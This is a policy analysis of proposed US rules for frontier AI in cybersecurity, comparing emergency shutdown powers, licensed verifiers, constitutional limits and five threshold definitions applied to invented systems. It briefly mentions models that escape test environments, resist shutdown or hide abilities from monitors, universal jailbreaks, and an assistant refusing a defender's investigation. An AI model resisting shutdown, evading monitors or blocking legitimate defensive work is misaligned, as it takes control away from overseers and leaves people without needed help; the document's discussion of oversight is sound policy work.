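The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By then federal agencies had been sued over it, and the group Protect Democracy had criticised the secrecy (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the vetting would reportedly cover only American developers' top products. If so, it would leave out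 the cheap Chinese models that criminals preferred to use with ARTEX.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet the threshold, and that nobody outside government had a chance to comment on the threshold. It also expects companies to come to feel obliged to participate, even though participation is voluntary. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to GAO. Many security staff at infrastructure companies will not learn the results either, although the order is meant to protect them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that a voluntary scheme misses any major developer that stays out.

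There are good reasons for some secrecy. Hickok accepts that a public benchmark could help adversaries learn which exploits the government can and cannot detect. The tasks may also involve unpatched flaws, and published tasks often end up in the next model's training data. The Semafor commentary adds that early access could give the government a head start on offensive and defensive work that it would want to keep private anyway.

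These reasons apply much more to the tasks than to the threshold. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that officials have long published export limits such as key lengths while keeping their assessment methods classified. The NSA could similarly announce that it will designate any model that takes over a hardened corporate network without human help in half of its attempts, and keep the test network secret. Foreign governments would then learn roughly what worries the NSA, but Britain's AISI already publishes results of this kind.

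### Public rules and licensed verifiers

The US House text of the FRONTIER Act would put a civilian official, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge. The Under Secretary would have to make every rule by the ordinary federal procedure, which means publishing a draft, taking comments and answering the important ones. A court can later set aside a rule that ignores the evidence. This procedure often takes a year or more, but the bill allows only 180 days for the first rules, which would set minimum contents for companies' safety frameworks.

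General rules cannot settle whether a particular new model is safe enough, so the largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess it. To get a licence, an organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. Once hired, it reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

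Private verifiers could make up for a shortage of government experts. CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. But the developer chooses its own verifier, and a verifier that wants to keep a customer has a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing its licence is meant to counter this. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Licensed verifiers would have little reason to fear lawsuits over a catastrophe, however, because the bill lets victims recover from them only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

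### Who can switch a model off?

Audits and rulemaking are too slow to respond to a serious jailbreak or an agent that has escaped its test environment. Three proposals would let the government stop a model quickly, but they differ on who makes the final decision.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply only to certain customers or uses, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. In June, such an order could have suspended the public assistant until Anthropic repaired its filter, while letting vetted defenders keep using the security tool. It would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers, including some distilled models that a compute threshold would miss. But it would bind only the developer,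 its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but may also choose the hearing officer. No court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on a claim that the emergency powers are unconstitutional. A provisional order can last 45 days, so an 18-day shutdown like the one in June could still begin and end before any judge looked at the evidence. A final order requires a written finding, which the Secretary must publish with any necessary redactions. The order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

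The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Another export-control letter on that ground would be unenforceable. But officials might argue that the clause did not apply if they gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage, or called the risk serious without calling it imminent.

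The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the same day, gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA. Under the House text, the Secretary may order a developer to suspend particular users or shut a model down, but only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. An incident need not involve a death, and can include a model resisting a shutdown instruction or hiding an ability from its monitors. But the Secretary could not act merely because tests showed that a model could disable a power grid. The bill also requires companies to build a way to shut their models down, which would be useful whichever institution made the decision.

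A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no standard of proof and no end date for an order, which may worry foreign customers. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Secretary of State had just asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

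Anthropic wants a judge to decide. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had shared with some congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, to halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be imminent, exceed the minimum harm in California's SB 53, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) adds that the department would have to explain why a milder measure would not work.

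Safety groups objected strongly to the draft bill. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who called the burden on the government absurdly high. The judge would owe no deference to the department's findings and would have to consider the harm to the developer. State courts could also lose their power to stop a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that companies would write their own safety standards. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) noted that the government could not act against a model likely to kill only a few people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the draft fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would only have to register, and without licensing he expects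 them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit.

Bullock also conceded that weaker emergency powers make some sense to anyone who doesn't trust the executive branch to use them fairly. Anthropic obviously has reasons for such distrust after June, as well as a commercial interest in being hard to shut down.

| Instrument | Burden of proof | Earliest action | Review | Likeliest misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
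| Executive Order 14409 | None stated | Access up to 30 days before release to partners | None under the order | Selective or unexplained labels |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | On the Secretary, at a hearing | Immediately | Hearing first, court only after a final order | Up to 45 days' pressure on a disfavoured company |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None stated | Immediately, but only after an incident | Reconsideration, then appeals court | An order with no end date |
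| Anthropic draft | On the Commerce Department | When a judge agrees | Judge decides before the model stops | Developers delay, or choose lenient evaluators |

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the bar should not be so high that the power is never used. In his statement, which appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promises clearer wording on state laws and compares the court procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answers that under workplace law the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. This suggests that a court can act quickly enough, and that most of the delay would come from how much the government must prove. A statute could let a judge halt a model for a few days on preliminary evidence and require full proof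 for anything longer.

It is also unclear how much protection the judge would provide. According to CNA, the draft bars every other agency from suspending a model, but Cimino says it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the government could bypass the judge by sending another letter like the one in June. The draft was still an early, private document in November (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)), so Anthropic may still clarify this.

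Rasser proposes a new agency with fixed leadership terms, built around CAISI. It would review models for 30 days before release. If a serious claim about a model arose later, the agency would have 72 hours to check it and could then impose a temporary restriction. That would be enough time because the agency would already have tested the model and would need to verify only the new claim. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Critics expect the companies to capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the process behind the June shutdown, which began with one company's private report to a cabinet secretary, is hardly better protected from influence. That seems right, but the agency would need far more money than CAISI has now.

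### Constitutional limits

American courts can strike down a law so vague that people cannot tell what it forbids or that officials can enforce it however they like. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law about crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court had no such objection to laws that apply a risk standard to what a person actually did. A rule based on what a model did in a test is therefore fairly safe from a vagueness challenge. Senator Warner's phrase "could be modified to exhibit" is more open to that challenge, because it requires a guess about a model that nobody has made.

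Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, particularly when the penalties are civil and a company can ask the regulator for guidance first. But if Congress attached penalties to the NSA's classified threshold, a developer that had never seen it could hardly have fair notice. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had changed its indecency policy without warning them. Congress could meet this objection by making a developer's duties begin only when the NSA told the developer in writing that its model was covered. The NSA could still treat two similar models differently, however.

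Congress may leave details to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. This test is lenient. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for lacking such a principle, both in 1935, and it rejected another challenge in 2025. An instruction to cover models that present catastrophic risk, defined by a stated number of deaths and amount of damage, would very probably pass. In the 2025 case, the Court also allowed a private company to help run a public fund because the regulator kept control. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers should be acceptable for the same reason, since they assess and refer while the Secretary issues the orders.

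An agency takes a bigger legal risk when it stretches an old statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency exercises a power of great economic and political importance. Rasser notes that this doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision against the administration's emergency tariffs, and that Legion LegalTech relied on it in its lawsuit over Fable. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency. If Congress wants an agency to define "frontier model", it should expressly give the agency that power.

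The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle to controls on publishing weights. The courts in the Bernstein and Junger encryption cases treated source code as speech, and judges are especially suspicious of rules that require a licence before publication. But in 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a DVD-unlocking program online. The court accepted that the program was speech but found that the order targeted what the program did. On that reasoning, Congress could restrict a model's working exploits more easily than its explanations of how an attack works.

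Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that they were, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Developers can also invoke their users' right to receive information, which does not depend on whether a machine has rights.

Bullock also sees a Fourth Amendment problem in the access that Anthropic's draft gives evaluators. The amendment limits searches of businesses as well as homes. In a 2015 case about hotel guest registers, the Supreme Court held that a business must have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review a search demand before it can be penalized for refusing. Congress could fix this with a short clause providing for that review.

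### Keeping the threshold current

The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its thresholds only every two years, and a change cannot take effect until 180 days after publication. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by a factor of about 13 in those two and a half years. Even then, the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold, not lower it to match.

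The AI Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to update the Act's main definitions every year. One definition also changes automatically with cloud prices, because it covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at current rates. At the chip speed and rental price assumed in the earlier examples, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If prices halved, the threshold would double to 1.4 × 10^26. A dollar threshold therefore keeps small developers exempt as computing gets cheaper, but it also exempts some models that were covered the year before and are just as dangerous.

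A capability threshold could change faster if the statute put the test in a technical annex that an agency could amend. For example, the statute might cover models that can take control of a hardened network without human help, while the annex would list the test networks, the token budget, the number of attempts and the safeguards to switch off during testing. Because public comment takes months, the statute could let the agency publish an interim change immediately and take comments afterwards. The change would lapse after 180 days unless the agency confirmed it.

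Some proposals would have the law expire after a set period. A June discussion draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have ended its audit and transparency duties after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). Its broadest limits on state laws would have expired at the same time, so developers would also have had a reason to support renewal. Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would keep its law in force for nine years and let a regulator set the standards during that time.

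Nine years is far too long to leave a threshold in force without review, though it may be reasonable for deciding whether an agency deserves its powers. Congress could make each threshold expire after a set period, perhaps one year, so that officials could not leave an old one in place by neglect. The law would then need a fallback, such as keeping the previous year's threshold in force for a few months, or one missed deadline would leave no model covered.

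## How would each definition classify the same systems?

What a threshold measures mainly determines which systems it covers, no matter how often officials update it. The illustration below applies five kinds of definition to the same five systems. The systems and their numbers are invented.

A large company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells it in two versions. The public gets an assistant with strong safeguards against hacking, and vetted defenders get a version with most of those safeguards removed. Someone else has downloaded an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, spent about $14,000 tuning it to write exploits, and advertised it on a criminal forum as a tool for breaking into company networks. A twelve-person security firm rents an ordinary model and has built software around it that automatically finds and exploits weaknesses. Small businesses buy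 this agent to test their own networks, and the firm's staff approve each exploit before it runs. Finally, a small model sets the speed of a town's water pumps and can do nothing else.

An examiner gives each system 20 attempts at taking over a simulated network.

| System | Training compute | Users | Successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public assistant | 3 × 10^26 | 200 million people | 0 (14 with safeguards off) |
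| Defenders' version | 3 × 10^26 (same model) | 400 vetted organisations | 14 |
| Tuned open model | 5 × 10^25, plus 10^22 for tuning | Anyone who downloads it | 7 (0 before tuning) |
| Testing agent | 4 × 10^25 (rented model) | 90 small businesses | 6 (0 with the examiner's own software) |
| Pump controller | 10^19 | One water utility | Cannot attempt the test |

To count a definition's errors, we first need to decide how the law should treat each system. Here, a good law puts special duties on the defenders' version, the tuned model and the testing agent, because all three will break into networks for their users. It puts no special duties on the public assistant or the pump controller.

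### Five tests applied to five systems

The purpose test covers systems designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, as in the Budapest Convention. The size test covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The harm test applies the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk without the bill's compute threshold. The capability test covers any model that, with its safeguards off, takes over the simulated network at least once, which is close to the lowest threshold Anterola and colleagues propose. The access test covers any AI that can help with hacking and is offered with reduced or no safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a related rule that would require outsiders who receive such versions of a model to protect them against theft and misuse.

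| Test | Public assistant | Defenders' version | Tuned open model | Testing agent | Pump controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No | No (error) | Yes | No (error) | No |
| Size | Yes (error) | Yes | No (error) | No (error) | No |
| Harm | Yes (error) | Yes | Yes | No (error) | No |
| Capability | Yes (error) | Yes | Yes | No (error) | No |
| Access | No | Yes | Yes | No (error) | No |

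Three tests cover the public assistant despite its safeguards. The size test counts only operations, and the capability test is applied with the safeguards off. The harm test, in the text before the US House of Representatives, includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The risk that someone steals the stored weights could be enough to meet that test, however well the assistant's filters work.

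The defenders' version passes the purpose test because its customers have lawful reasons to use it, although it can take over the network in most attempts.

The purpose test covers the tuned model only because of the advertisement. The size test misses it because tuning raises the total only to 5.001 × 10^25 operations. California's legislators expected gaps of this kind. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, contains the same warning about smaller companies' models as the Illinois bill mentioned earlier. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have counted a covered model tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations as a "covered model derivative". The tuned model here would not have qualified, because the original model was too small to be covered.

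The harm test almost fails to cover the tuned model too, because posting the weights arguably makes the model's help publicly available. The model still meets the definition under the clause on cyberattacks without human oversight.

None of the five tests covers the testing agent. The firm sells it for lawful testing, the rented model is below 10^26 operations and has its usual safeguards, and an attack on a small business would not reach the minimum harm. The capability test does not cover it because the examiner runs every model with the same standard software, while the agent's added capability comes from the firm's own software. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites an experiment in which an automated search for better software greatly improved what an open-weight model could do. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews laws and codes with training-compute thresholds and finds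 none that attaches a duty to how a model is run. The U.S. Senate text of Senator Warner's bill covers systems "combining multiple artificial intelligence models", but the agent combines one model with ordinary software.

Every test correctly excludes the pump controller, but two of them only narrowly. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes a model "evading control" of its user. If the controller ignored an operator's command to stop and the burst pipes injured 51 people, a lawyer could argue that it met the definition. The controller also has no safeguards against hacking, because it needs none. An access rule therefore has to specify which models can help with hacking, which requires the capability test.

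### Ten errors and who pays for them

Ten of the 25 classifications are wrong. Three tests wrongly cover the public assistant, and the other seven errors leave out a system that the law should cover. Five of those seven involve the testing agent. The count depends on which systems the law should cover. It would be five if the testing agent needs no special duties, and nine if the law should cover the assistant because a thief could remove its safeguards.

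When a law wrongly covers an assistant, it harms the assistant's developer and users, including defenders. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's Opus to investigate, but Opus refused because of its safeguards. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead, which a small hospital might not know how to run. Anthropic's own safeguards caused this refusal, but a law that kept capable assistants off the market would have a similar effect on many more people. Safeguards alone seem to hinder most defenders less than such a law would. Users of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 told CyberScoop that the safeguards hindered their defensive work without seriously preventing it.

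When a law misses a dangerous system, its developer saves money, while the people harmed may never have used AI. Legislators will therefore hear often from companies whose products are wrongly covered, but may hear little about the missed systems until there is an attack.

The same duty can also burden one company far more than another. Suppose tests, records and customer checks cost $200,000 a year. That is 0.001% of revenue for an assistant developer that earns $20 billion, but nearly 7% for a security firm that earns $3 million. The attack on the town without water, described earlier, cost $40 million, so the firm's duty would break even if it prevented one such attack in 200 years. But if the cost drove the firm out of business, its 90 customers might stop testing their networks. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* predicts that agents like the firm's will bring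 such testing to organisations that cannot afford it now. Leaving the firm out of the definition may therefore be the less harmful mistake, unless its agent is much better than what attackers already have.

### A layered statute

No single test classifies all five systems correctly, so several researchers have proposed combining them. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter, then use capability thresholds to decide which precautions a developer must take. Rules for particular applications would depend on how the system is used, and criminal law would apply regardless of compute. They advise attaching light duties to crude measures and reserving heavier ones for measures that track risk more closely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute and capability thresholds as tools for different purposes. The Institute for Law &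 AI made a similar recommendation to California, and its comments add tiered requirements and exemptions.

Other proposals concern who may use a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing thresholds mostly determine what developers must do, and would use the same tests to decide who may obtain a dangerous ability as well. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) would assign each version of a hacking agent to a release tier based on its test results.

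A statute based on these ideas could have four layers:

1. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must have it tested. So must anyone who publishes or sells a version of such a model tuned for hacking. Size has no other consequence.
2. Heavier duties begin if the model takes over the simulated network at least once in 20 attempts with its safeguards off. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the examiner first tunes the model for hacking with up to 10^23 operations, which would cost about $140,000.
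3. The duties depend on how the developer offers the model. A public product may stay on sale while its safeguards pass an outside test. A version with reduced safeguards may go only to vetted customers who can show that they have permission to test their targets. The developer may not publish the weights unless equally capable ones are already free to download. A model in internal use needs protection against theft and secure isolation during tests.
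4. Computer-crime law applies to anyone who breaks into a system or supplies a tool for doing so, whatever the size of the model.

Anthropic's framework also starts at 10^25 operations, but it exempts a developer unless its annual AI revenue is above $500 million or its annual budget for AI research and development is above $1 billion. The layered statute leaves out that condition because its first duty is cheap. Twenty attempts would cost about $3,400 in computing at $168 each, the typical cost of a successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range. The second layer's tuning budget sets a limit on modification that Warner's phrase "could be modified" lacks.

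Companies already do much of what the third layer requires for versions with reduced safeguards. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to extend its programme for defenders to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. However, vetting may not reduce the danger enough. Under Anterola and colleagues' rough assumptions, controls would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They treat this figure as a target for auditors to check, not as evidence that any existing programme meets it.

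The order in which the layers take effect also matters. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines a federal plan that OpenAI published in June. The plan would require an official test before release, but examiners could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the examiners missed their deadline. Khan objects that the plan depends on test methods that do not yet exist, and that Congress might displace state laws before the federal replacement works. A layered statute could avoid the second problem by leaving state laws in force until officials have published a working test. If examiners miss a deadline, the statute could let the developer release a product with safeguards, which officials can still restrict later, but not the weights.

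### What the layers still get wrong

| System | Above 10^25 operations? | Test result | Consequence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public assistant | Yes | Above the line | Stays on sale with tested safeguards | Yes |
| Defenders' version | Yes | Above the line | Vetted customers only | Yes |
| Tuned open model | Yes | Above the line | Illegal to publish | Yes, but with little effect |
| Testing agent | Yes, through the rented model | Model below the line | None | No |
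| Pump controller | No | None | None | Yes |

The statute classifies the tuned model correctly, but the person who posted it is anonymous and copies are already circulating. The better chance to prevent this was when the original developer released the weights. The examiner's tuning would probably have revealed the danger then, since $14,000 of tuning was enough to produce seven successes. But this safeguard works only if the law reaches the developer, and it may not reach Chinese developers.

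The testing agent falls outside the definition because the examiner tests the rented model without the firm's software. A legislature could cover it by also requiring tests of agents that companies sell for security work, and the firm would then have to vet its customers. But the firm could become subject to this duty without changing anything, if the provider of its rented model installed a better version. Attackers who write similar software for themselves would still not be covered, because they don't sell it. The rented model's provider may be better able to act, because it can see when a customer's requests add up to an attack and can ask for proof of permission.

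The public assistant is classified correctly only while its safeguards hold. If somebody published a universal jailbreak, 200 million unvetted people could get roughly the same capabilities as the 400 vetted organisations, so the statute would also need a power to suspend public access.

The statute does not cover the pump controller, but the controller's failure could still leave the town without water. Safety rules for industrial control systems, such as the EU's rules for high-risk AI, should address that risk.
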